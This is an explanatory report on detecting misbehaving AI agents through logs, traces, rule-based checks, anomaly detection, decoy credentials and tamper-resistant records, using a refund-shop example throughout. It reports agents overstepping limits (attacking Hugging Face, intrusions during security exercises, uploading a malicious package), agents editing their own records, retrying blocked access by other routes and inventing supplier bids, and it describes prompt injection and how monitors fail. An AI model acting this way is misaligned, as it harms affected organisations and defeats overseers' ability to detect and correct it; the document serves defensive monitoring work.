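# Detecting faulty or malicious AI agents: anomaly detection, user reports and detection time

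## What agents do wrong and what it means to detect it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a browser or a payment system. An agent that goes wrong can delete files, send money or break into a computer, whereas a chatbot can only give a bad answer. Detecting a faulty or malicious agent means recognising such behaviour early enough for someone to stop it, using the records that the agent's software keeps or complaints from the people it affects.

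The research is recent, and all 90 core studies surveyed in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) have been published since 2024. It is already needed, because agents have broken the rules set for them. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) analyses 18 documented incidents of this kind, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

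### One run of an agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds, with 10,000 runs a day. A run starts when a customer writes in and ends when the agent stops. The shop has given the model four tools, which look up an order, check the refund policy, issue a refund and send an email. A normal run uses each tool once. The software around the model, called the harness, passes the customer's message to the model, carries out whatever tool calls it makes, and returns the results to it.

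Suppose a customer writes that the kettle in order 48213 arrived broken. The model writes a line or two of reasoning (there is an order number, so look it up) and calls the order tool, which returns one kettle, $45, delivered nine days ago. With that result added to its input, the model reasons again and calls the policy tool, which returns the rule that damaged goods qualify for a refund within 30 days. The model then refunds $45 to the original card and emails the customer. Because every step builds on the results before it, an early mistake affects the later steps. If the first call fetches order 48231 instead, the model can do everything else correctly and still refund the wrong person.

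The ordered record of all this is the trace; other writers call it a trajectory or a transcript. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write it as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)}

where I is the instruction, and each step consists of some reasoning r, an action a and an observation o, meaning whatever the tool returned. The kettle run has n = 4.

A trace records what the agent did and wrote, which may differ from what happened in the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its transcript that the flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The refund agent can likewise send an email promising money that the payment system never sends.

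Shops and airlines are a standard setting for research on agents. The retail half of *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, gives the agent tools for looking up orders, products and users, and a written policy it must follow. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes such an agent's output as "not only a conversation but also a sequence of consequential operational actions".

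### Four sources of bad behaviour

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG* (2026) separates the source of a risk, the form it takes in the agent's behaviour, and the harm that follows. It criticises the many lists of agent risks that put "prompt injection", which is a source, next to "unauthorised access", which is a form of behaviour. Its sources are the user's input, what the agent observes in its environment, external tools, and failures inside the model. For detection, a slightly different division is more useful. It groups the pages the agent reads with tool results, because both reach the model as text that somebody may have tampered with, and it splits internal failures into honest mistakes and forbidden shortcuts.

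Some of what agents do wrong is plain error. In customer service, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, policy breaches, unfinished transactions and misread requests. When an agent has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly, the most common error is a wrong argument to a tool, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The same paper cites ToolEmu, a 2024 test in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. Those models are long out of date and the rate should not be applied to current ones, but the type of mistake is still familiar. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that is told to clear out old files and deletes active ones because their names contain the word "old".

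An agent can also pursue its assigned goal by means that its operator forbids or never considered. Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated businesses, had Claude Opus 5 run vending machines for a simulated year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model reached a record mean balance of $11,182 while it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Lemieux and Abouzeid see a common pattern in the real incidents: when the permitted route to its goal is blocked, the agent substitutes another. They borrow the idea from the sociologist Robert Merton, who called this "innovation" in people, and point out that the substitute could just as well be a safe stop.

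In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. For example, a browsing agent opens a web page that contains an instruction addressed to AI agents, and it starts sending its owner's data elsewhere. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) uses this example and counts it as unintentional harm, along with the errors and shortcuts above, because the operator who deployed the agent did not want this to happen.

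The remaining case is a user who directs the agent to do harm. For example, a fraudster tells the refund agent to send a stranger's refund to his own card, perhaps with wording that tricks the model into bypassing its safety training. The agent may be working exactly as instructed.

An entry in the shop's log might read "refund issued, order 48213, $450" when the kettle cost $45. The agent may have misplaced a decimal point. If the shop grades it on customer ratings, it may have inflated the refund to get a good one. The photo of the broken kettle may have contained small print telling any AI system to refund ten times the price, or the customer may have talked the agent into it. The log entry would be identical in all four cases. Any record of the difference would be earlier in the trace, in the customer's message, the attachment or the agent's reasoning.

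It is sometimes unclear whether an agent was working against its user or made an ordinary error. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of AI systems working against their users, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing an objective at odds with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or lost track of the instruction. The study's classifier defaults to ordinary error in ambiguous cases, and the study describes the boundary between scheming and error as inherently blurred.

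Anthropic had the same difficulty even with access to its own models' full reasoning. In July 2026 it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged the events "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later added two alignment problems to the operational one. In a still later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models believed, after its researchers restarted the models from points inside the original traces with the evidence edited.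 Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, kept acting much as before when the signs of a real environment became clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. The record of the incidents had not changed, but because of these experiments Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore give separate ratings to the evidence that an agent acted and the evidence of why it did, and they use words like "believed" only for what a reasoning trace contains. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey of log analysis, where anomaly detection establishes whether abnormal behaviour is present and diagnosis locates or explains a failure. An alarm on the $450 refund is useful before anyone knows the cause, but the right repair depends on the cause. A decimal error calls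 for a check on amounts, a bought rating for a different way of grading the agent, small print in a photo for a filter on attachments, and a fraudster for a blocked account. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook poisoned shared memory (text an attacker had slipped into the agents' stored notes) for misalignment of the model. A team that makes this mistake may retrain the model and leave the poisoned memory in place.

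### Rare behaviour and bad behaviour

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from a baseline, a description of what is normal. A person can write the baseline as rules, or a program can learn it from past traces. Being unusual is separate from being harmful, and the refund agent's behaviour can be either, both or neither.

| | Fine | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare** | A customer has six damaged orders, and the agent looks up all six before it pays anything | The agent issues 40 refunds to one card within a single run |
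| **Common** | Look up order, check policy, issue refund, send email | The policy tool returns last year's rules, and the agent refunds orders that no longer qualify |

More behaviour belongs in the rare but fine cell than one might expect, because capable models find unusual solutions. Anthropic's guide to evaluations describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 discovered a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but the customer got a better result. Clumsy behaviour can belong in this cell too. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as aligned if it serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. An inefficient or exploratory step meets that standard, even if it turns out not to help. Liu and colleagues instead class a run as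 anomalous if a shorter one would have had the same outcome. Both definitions are defensible, but a detector built on one will appear to perform poorly when tested on the other.

Anomaly detection has trouble with the common and bad cell. Say the shop has cut its return window from 60 days to 30, the policy tool still serves the old page, and 600 runs a day concern orders between 31 and 60 days old. At $40 a refund, the shop loses $24,000 a day. Every one of those runs follows the normal sequence with normal amounts. If a detector learned its baseline from last month's traces, and the fault was already in them, it learned the fault as normal behaviour. Once somebody repairs the policy tool, the sudden increase in correct refusals will look anomalous.

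So anomaly detection alone is not enough, at least where the baseline comes from the agent's own history. Detecting the outdated policy requires a standard from outside the traces, such as a rule that compares each refund with the current return window, and someone must have written that rule. Chetan Arora, a software and security specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against", and that many organisations deploy agents without stating what the agent may do. He expects current monitors to miss, among other things, the use of an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended.

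Users' judgments are another outside standard. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Pochampally et al. (2026) argue that an agent can pass every check on the system's side and still fail the user who delegated the task, by doing it in a way the user did not expect. They build their catalogue of failures from users' own accounts. But users may not report errors in their favor. In the shop, a customer who gets $40 too much probably won't write in, though one whom the agent wrongly refuses will.

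### Measuring detection, and the chain from log to containment

A detector is any automatic procedure that scores an agent's behaviour and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that on one day 20 of the refund agent's 10,000 runs are bad, and the detector flags 115 runs, of which 15 are bad. Three ratios describe how it did:

- Recall, the share of bad runs that the detector flags: 15 / 20 = 75%.
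- False positive rate, the share of good runs that it flags: 100 / 9,980, or about 1%.
- Precision, the share of flagged runs that are in fact bad: 15 / 115, or about 13%.

A poor detector can score well on any one of these measures. Ning and colleagues had people label 2,264 steps taken by computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, and found 1,000 of them misaligned. They then tested several detectors on the steps. InferAct, an earlier method they adapted to the task, had a recall of 96.0% but a precision of 48.4% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Flagging every step would have given a precision of 44%, and the published figures imply that InferAct flagged about four in five of the aligned steps. DeAction, the team's own method, had a lower recall of 74.0% on the same model, but its precision was 88.2% and its false positive rate was about 8%. The team ran the comparison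 themselves, so the size of the gap deserves some caution, but few operators would keep a detector that flags most of an agent's aligned steps.

A detector with perfect recall can still find a bad action too late to prevent irreversible damage. Detection delay is the time from the first bad action until a detector or a person recognises it. Time to harm is the time from the first bad action until the first damage that cannot be undone. If the agent issues the $450 refund at 2 pm and the shop can cancel payments until the bank collects them at 6 pm, the time to harm is four hours. A scan of the day's log at 2 am finds the refund after twelve hours, eight hours too late to cancel it.

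Recognition is also only one link in a chain:

log → detector or user report → review → containment

The harness writes the log, and a detector scores it or a customer complains. A reviewer, human or model, decides whether the alert is real. If it is, containment stops the agent and removes its access. A detector can be a blocking check, which an action must pass before the harness carries it out, or an after-the-fact check, which reads the log once the action is done. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has described a blocking version in which one AI system reviews each proposed action, pauses the run if the action looks harmful and hands the case to a person. The Indian Express reports that METR found this can fail if the action falls outside the monitor's criteria, never reaches the monitor or evades detection, or if the human reviewer wrongly clears it. A better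 detector would help with some of these failures, but not when the action never reaches the detector or the reviewer makes the mistake.

Containment means pausing the run, revoking the agent's credentials or cutting its network routes. In the shop, the quickest way is to remove the agent's payment tool. That stops the bad refunds at once, but also the good ones, which on the day above were 9,980 runs out of 10,000.

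## What agent logs contain and how far they can be trusted

Detection, review and containment all depend on logs, but no single log covers everything an agent does. Different companies record different parts of a run, and some parts leave no record.

### Layers of the record

In the refund shop, evidence about the $450 refund for a $45 kettle could be in any of seven places.

| Layer | What it reveals | Who usually holds it |
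|---|---|---|
| Model reasoning | What the model wrote before it chose $450 | The model's developer, which may not pass on the full text |
| Tool calls and results | Which order the agent looked up, what amount it sent, what came back | The shop, or whoever runs the gateway to the tools |
| Harness | Retries, refused calls, decisions of safety filters, model version | The shop or the agent's vendor |
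| Host machine | Programs started and files changed | The machine's owner or a cloud provider |
| Network | Which addresses the agent contacted, and how much data it sent | The network's operator |
| Identity and credentials | Which key or account made the request, and with what permissions | The shop's security team or its login provider |
| Receiving system | The request that arrived and the money that moved | The payment company |

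The upper layers are better for explaining an action, while the lower layers are better for confirming that it happened. If the model wrote that a generous refund should earn a good rating, its reasoning rules out a misplaced decimal point as the cause. The payment company's log shows that $450 left the account, but not why. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that traditional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection. They called for records of the reasoning layer.

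Outsiders can read an agent's raw reasoning only if the developer shares it, and the developer can limit how much of it they publish. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the July attack on Hugging Face, drew on about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning that OpenAI had supplied. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of this reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased others.

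The host layer matters most for agents with a shell. If an agent runs a script that changes 300 files and opens a network connection, the tool log may contain only the command that started the script. The file changes and the connection appear only in the host and network logs.

In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. They recommend monitoring the model, harness, host and network, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that this list omits identity, the layer through which a deployed agent acts on other systems. He has a commercial interest, but his point is sound. If a shop's agent copies a payment key and uses it from another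 machine, that use will appear in a log of the key's use but not in the shop's harness and host logs. Saul (2026), who runs customer incident response at Amazon Web Services, tells operators to list an AI system's execution roles, API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident.

### From a refund run to a detector's input

Most detectors need numbers or sequences, so somebody has to convert the raw record first. The usual starting point is OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software runs. It divides a run into spans, each of which is one timed step. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the whole run is an "invoke_agent" span, a call to the model is a "chat" span and a tool call is an "execute_tool" span. The $450 run could look like this:

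| Span | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Content, if captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent refund_agent | 0.0 | 11.1 | |
| chat | 0.0 | 2.1 | Customer's message and photo |
| execute_tool look_up_order | 2.1 | 0.3 | 48213 → kettle, $45 |
| chat | 2.4 | 1.8 | |
| execute_tool check_policy | 4.2 | 0.2 | Damaged → refund within 30 days |
| chat | 4.4 | 2.0 | |
| execute_tool issue_refund | 6.4 | 0.9 | 48213, $450 → paid |
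| chat | 7.3 | 2.4 | |
| execute_tool send_email | 9.7 | 0.4 | Order 48213, refund issued |
| chat | 10.1 | 1.0 | |

These ten spans make a short trace. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) says a typical run has tens to a few hundred spans, and gives a figure of 64 for one database assistant. It also argues that a trace has little use for diagnosis unless it identifies the agent and includes safety-filter decisions and messages between agents.

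The last column matters most, but it may be empty. In OpenTelemetry, recording the system instructions and the messages sent to the model is opt-in, so by default an operator may log names, times and token counts without the text. Omitting the text loses less information for ordinary software. *Agent System Operations* (2026) points out that ordinary services call each other in fixed formats, whereas a model generates much of what passes between the steps of an agent's run, and this text can vary between runs.

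The conventions are still in development. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a rule that the span of a tool call must name the tool. A detector that learned its baseline before such a change may flag the new format as new behaviour.

The next step is to group spans into sessions. A conversation identifier lets the shop connect today's run with tomorrow's if the customer writes back. Grouping takes more work when there are several agents. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following one request requires joining the logs of all the agents it reached.

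The simplest features are totals per time window, such as refunds or dollars refunded per hour. The shop has about 417 runs an hour. If each pays out $40 on average, the hourly total is about $16,700, and the extra $405 on one kettle raises it by 2.4%, which nobody would notice. Counting refunds per card would immediately expose a run that sends 40 refunds to one card, so what the detector can find depends largely on what it counts.

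A program can also compute such figures for each run. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) cites one detector that reduces an OpenTelemetry trace to 16 numbers, with a reported detection rate of up to 98% for silent failures. Another detector built on OpenTelemetry traces had a false positive rate of 66.7% on benign data.

Tool sequences show the order of an agent's calls, which counts leave out. An agent that issues a refund before checking the policy has normal counts but an abnormal sequence. The $450 run passes this test too, because it makes the usual four calls in the usual order.

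A program can use the text by turning it into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Zavrak computes 384 numbers for the arguments of each tool call and 384 for the response, but first cuts each text to 512 characters, so the embedding misses anything an attacker plants after that point. Embeddings also represent amounts poorly, and "refund $45" and "refund $450" probably get similar lists. A rule that compares the refund with the order price is exact and takes less computation.

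A graph records how the calls relate to each other. In Zavrak's version, every tool call is a node, and an edge joins each call to the next. Another edge joins two calls if the later one reuses text from the earlier one's response. Text counts as reused if the later call contains the response's first 50 characters, or any of its first five words that is longer than four characters. If the order tool's response begins with "48213", edges connect the lookup to the refund and the email, since both reuse that number. The price, "$45", adds no edge because it is too short.

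Zavrak measured how much these representations contribute, using 605 benign and 3,797 attacked sessions from a benchmark called RAS-Eval. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random benign one; guessing gives 0.5. Detectors without text, which used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical fingerprint of the arguments, reached about 0.64. Adding embeddings raised this above 0.89. Decision-tree methods that pooled a session's embeddings and did not use the graph scored highest, at 0.975, while the best graph network reached 0.917.

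All these results are for tasks absent from the training data. When Zavrak split the sessions at random, the AUROC without text rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because a detector could learn which tools went with which tasks. Even the 0.975 may overstate how well a detector would perform in real use. The benign sessions came from eight models and the attacked ones from a single model, so a detector may partly have learned how that model writes. Text still plausibly has an advantage over metadata, because these attacks mostly change what a call contains and not the pattern of calls, as in the $450 run.

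Commercial services also depend on content. The service described in Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* covers only agents whose telemetry includes prompts and responses. It analyzes the records after the fact, screening sessions with statistical models that need little compute and then examining the flagged sessions down to individual tool calls.

### When only the tool calls are visible

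Some operators cannot see the agent's prompts or reasoning, but they can still place a gateway between the agent and its tools and record every call and response that passes through. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *TraceAegis* because confidentiality often prevents access to anything more. Zavrak's detector also needs only this record.

A gateway is enough to catch the $450 refund. The order tool returns a price of $45, and four seconds later a request for $450 goes to the refund tool. A rule that compares the two amounts can block the payment, whichever model made the request. The gateway can also show one customer's order data going into an email to somebody else.

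The gateway's log cannot show which of the four possible causes led to the refund, because the customer's message, the photo and the model's reasoning never pass through the gateway. If a user told an agent to delete 200 files, the log would not contain that instruction either. It also omits plans that the agent has written down but not yet carried out, which are a main reason for monitoring reasoning text. An agent with a shell may be able to reach a system directly, leaving no entry in the gateway's log.

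### Records that an agent can change

If an agent can edit its own trace, the trace is weak evidence, because whatever made the agent misbehave could also make it edit the trace. In the Hugging Face incident, agents altered parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though all the alterations it saw were small. Logs can also have gaps, and METR reports that a small fraction of the activity related to the attack is missing from its datasets.

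The October 2026 practices call for keeping agents away from monitoring processes and logs. They also ask organisations to retain time-stamped, tamper-resistant records, including the actions and tool calls that a control rejected, as National Law Review reports. Rejected calls are easy to discard because they did no damage, but an investigator looking into an attempt to read a password file can learn a good deal from five earlier attempts that were refused.

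One way to do this is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The harness sends each event to a separate system as it happens, using a credential that can add entries and do nothing else. The agent holds no credential for that system. The store can also chain its entries together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint stored with the previous entry, and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Changing entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controlled the whole store could recompute the chain, so the operator should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint outside the store.

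This protects an entry once it is in the store. But if the agent can interfere with the logging program, it can falsify an entry before it is stored, and the store will preserve the false version. So the recording also has to happen outside the agent's reach, for example at the gateway, and the operator needs a second record to check the log against.

The receiving system's log can serve as that second record. TechRadar's contributor recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence. Suppose the shop's traces show 9,412 refunds in a day and the payment company's log shows 9,415. Matching the records by order number, amount and time reveals three payments with no trace. Somebody may have used the agent's key elsewhere, the harness may have lost some events, or the agent may have acted outside the recorded route. The comparison also reveals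 any refunds in the traces that the payment company never paid.

The comparison works only if the agent has its own credential. If it shares a payment key with the shop's staff, the payment company cannot tell the staff's refunds from the agent's. Matching logs prove only that the action took place, since both would show $450 for the kettle even if that amount was wrong.

Logs kept by the system that receives an agent's actions can be valuable when the agent belongs to somebody else. According to the blog post *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from logs. Hugging Face did not run the agents, so this evidence did not depend on the agents' own reports of their actions.

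### What NIST found missing

NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after deployment in April and May 2025, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST AI 800-4, combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. It lists problems that practitioners raised but does not measure how common each one is. The workshops also took place before the agent incidents of 2026.

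Systems spread over many machines produce fragmented logs, and communication delays prevent a simultaneous record of every agent's state. Monitoring teams often lack direct access to the model's reasoning, its training data and the outside applications that use its output. Agent identifiers are not standardised, so it is hard to attribute unexpected behaviour to a particular agent. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts, for which the employer has no logs.

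Other problems would remain even with a perfect log. One participant said, "It’s often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, called for thresholds for triggering a review, and said it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly. They also thought that organisations underused the telemetry they already had. The refund shop, for example, could store every order price and every refund for a year without ever comparing them.

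NIST now plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents and may update its general guidance on log management, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Retention and privacy

An accurate log is no help if the operator has deleted it, and some platforms keep very little log data. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) says that Agentverse, a service that hosts agents, offers only a rolling window of recent log entries, with no searchable history.

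A TechRadar contributor writes that business systems typically keep audit logs for 90 days. He also notes that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days. A victim that keeps logs for 90 days would then have six days to save its earliest evidence. Logs have to be kept long enough for somebody to request them, and outsiders may take months to do so.

Keeping everything for longer reduces privacy. The kettle trace includes a name, an address, a purchase, a payment card and a photo taken in somebody's home. Removing all the text would protect the customer but, going by Zavrak's figures, would also remove most of the signal. Rao and colleagues cite a source that calls this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". They add that removing names may not be enough, since timestamps and details of an agent's activity can still identify a user. Activity logs may also contain personal data that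 a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can block sharing too, which hinders outside investigators even when the evidence exists.

The shop can reduce the conflict by treating fields differently. It could keep times, tool names and amounts for a year, but delete the full text after 90 days unless a reviewer has flagged the run. Instead of deleting card numbers, which would hide 40 refunds to one card, it could replace each number with a random code that stays the same for that card.

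The shop may have to erase a customer's data on request, but append-only storage does not allow deletion. The shop can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy that key when the customer requests erasure. The log entries and their fingerprints then stay in place, but nobody can read the text. Erasing a customer's data after an incident has begun may destroy evidence. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence preservation with their retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident.

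## Rules, thresholds and tests for sudden or gradual change

The simplest detectors compare an agent's actions with rules a person has written, such as a list of permitted tools or a maximum refund. They take so little computation that an operator can run them before every action and block any action that breaks a rule. Statistical tests on counts look for a change in how often something happens, so they need several hours or days of data.

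### Rules for single actions and single runs

*AgentSpec* (2025) is a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response. One example rule asks the user to confirm a financial transaction if the amount is above a threshold. The shop's rule against the $450 refund is triggered by a call to the refund tool and blocks the call if the amount is above the order's price. A flat limit of $500 would let that refund through.

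| Rule | Example in the shop | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed-tool list | Only the four refund tools | Small print in a photo leads the agent to try a shell | Any misuse of the refund tool |
| Argument limit | No refund above the order's price | $450 for a $45 kettle | $45 refunded on the wrong customer's order |
| Rate or cost cap | Two refunds per card per day | 40 refunds to one card | One wrong refund on each of 600 cards |
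| Loop counter | Stop after five identical calls in a row | Endless lookups of an order that does not exist | A loop in which the order number changes each time |
| Retry after denial | Flag a second route to something just refused | Ten refunds of $45 after a refused $450 | Anything no tool refused |
| Decoy credential | A fake payment key in the agent's files | Anyone who tries the fake key | Misuse of the real key |

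An allowed-tool list can be narrower than the agent's full set of tools. *ActGov* (2026) first restricts the agent to the minimum permissions for its current task and then checks each call against further rules. For example, a shop's agent does not need the refund tool when a customer only wants to know where a parcel is. *Agentao* (2026) can allow a call, deny it or ask a person to decide. It can apply fixed safety checks before the ordinary rules, so that a broad "allow" rule does not override them.

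Many companies already have a written policy for staff, and *NOMOS* (2026) turns sentences from such a policy into rules on tool calls. For an airline, one rule blocks the flight-change tool if the reservation is in basic economy. Each rule keeps its source sentence, which a blocked agent receives with the error so that it can replan. The system takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed.

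Precise rules require tools with precise arguments. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a ban on uploading copies of a sensitive file. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the rule can follow each copy and lift the ban once the agent has rewritten the contents. If the agent has only a general shell, every event is a line of command text, and the rule can only approximate the ban. For example, a pattern that matches an upload command will probably miss the same command inside a script.

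Some faults involve several calls that are each acceptable on their own. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system whose rules can trace data back through earlier events, including events in other agents' runs. Such a rule could keep one customer's address out of an email to another customer, even with five steps in between.

Caps on time and resource use can stop an agent even when nobody understands the fault. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) set small language models to steal records from a mock database, and capped each session of the main experiment at 8 web requests, 8 model turns, 30,000 tokens and 90 seconds. In a separate trial with six agents, a 180-second limit stopped all five attackers before any other defence acted, but it also stopped the sixth agent, a legitimate one that had not finished its work.

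Loop limits mostly save time and money. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) added an automatic stop for agents stuck in loops. It ended the run after 10 steps in all five trials, compared with 30 steps without it.

Dubey also tested two rules that check an agent's finished work. One recomputes the agent's stated total from the tool results it received, and the other confirms that it made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures, with no false positives among 63 good runs. A statistical monitor on the same runs caught 54% of failures and wrongly flagged 11 of the good runs. Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in that set, which favours them. On 120 new runs, however, the unchanged checks still caught 93% of failures, with no false positives among 64 good runs. The tasks had a computable total and a known list of required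 calls, which is true of refunds but usually not of open-ended research.

### Denied access, then another route

An OpenAI agent summarizing public medical spending data was refused access to Australia's Medicare website and then tried another way in. Chetan Arora, a specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that trying another route after a refusal is a warning sign, and that the monitoring should not have classed it as routine.

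A rule that flagged every new attempt after a block would flag a lot of sensible behaviour, because some products expect agents to try another approach when an action is blocked. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude then looks for a different approach. Cursor, whose coding tool has a similar check, reports that a blocked agent can often narrow the action, choose another tool or skip the risky step. Cursor's own early figures show that only about 7% of chats lead to at least one interruption of the user.

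A better rule depends on what the second attempt would achieve. If the refund tool refuses $450 and the agent then tries $45, the agent has corrected itself. If it sends ten refunds of $45 instead, it is still trying to pay out $450. The shop can separate these cases by adding up all refunds on an order and comparing the sum with the price. Website access is harder to check with a sum, so the rule needs to compare the permission each route requires. If a page refuses access, the agent can get the same statistics from another public page but should not guess a password for the first one.

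Claude Code also returns the agent to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*. This catches an agent that keeps trying blocked actions, but one that gets through on its second attempt never reaches the limit.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy is a fake asset with no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. The idea is older than language-model agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces it to Spitzner, who described fake accounts, files, database records and credentials, and to Juels and Rivest, who added decoy passwords to password databases. A thief who cracks such a database can't tell which passwords are decoys, and trying a decoy alerts the owner.

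Agents complicate this because they need real credentials for their work. The prototype in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) keeps the real credentials in the software that runs the tools and puts only decoys in the text that the model reads. The agent can still use its tools, and a decoy in its output reveals a leak without exposing a working key. The method does not cover credentials that the agent passes in the structured arguments of a tool call.

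Ghifiardi tested whether agents would access decoys. In a first trial, the mock database had a fake backup file and a fake internal service as decoys, and a debugging page that leaked the real key. The model read the real key and exported the records in six requests, without touching a decoy. Ghifiardi ran only one session with each arrangement of decoys, but the result makes sense because an agent with a working key has no reason to keep searching.

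Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the leak had been and ran 60 sessions with another small model:

| Debugging page | Sessions with stolen records | Sessions in which the attacker lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from fixing the leak. The decoy identified the attacker and cut it off, which matters if the attacker would otherwise try something else. In the one remaining session, the model presented a key that the system did not recognise. The instructions had told the models where to look, so the 19 catches are weak evidence of how often an agent would find a decoy by itself.

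In a later trial, the three agents that used a decoy lost access 39 to 59 seconds after they received it. In another trial, a legitimate agent that already held the correct key used a decoy that looked like a leaked key instead, and lost its access too. Ghifiardi recommends a response that is easy to undo, such as the 15-minute loss of access in these experiments. The models had 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

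### The written boundary of authority

Except for loop counters and some caps, these rules require somebody to have stated what the agent may do. Arora calls the point where an agent exceeds the authority given to it the "delegated-autonomy boundary". He also warns in The Indian Express that an agent's scope can grow as it gains tools and systems, without anyone deciding whether its original task still justifies them.

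The refund agent's boundary might allow it to refund an order once, for no more than the order's price, to the original card and within 30 days of delivery, and require a person to approve anything above $200. Each of these clauses can become a rule, but the shop would need a reviewer to judge whether the agent followed an instruction like "Be fair to customers".

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a boundary set in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. It recommends a permission rule for a lasting guarantee. A "deny" rule applies before the model that checks actions is consulted, and neither that model nor the user's wishes can override it. The checking model also ignores auto-mode settings stored in the code project, because settings in a downloaded project could otherwise grant it permissions.

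Anthropic's guide is fairly strict about when the wording of a request extends the agent's authority. Asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not.

Instead of writing rules, thresholds or tests, an operator could have a person approve every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people tend to get tired of clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

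### Thresholds on a count

A rule is used to check whether a single action is permitted, so it cannot reveal that permitted or blocked actions have become more frequent. To detect such an increase, an operator can count these actions and raise an alarm when the count is unusually high.

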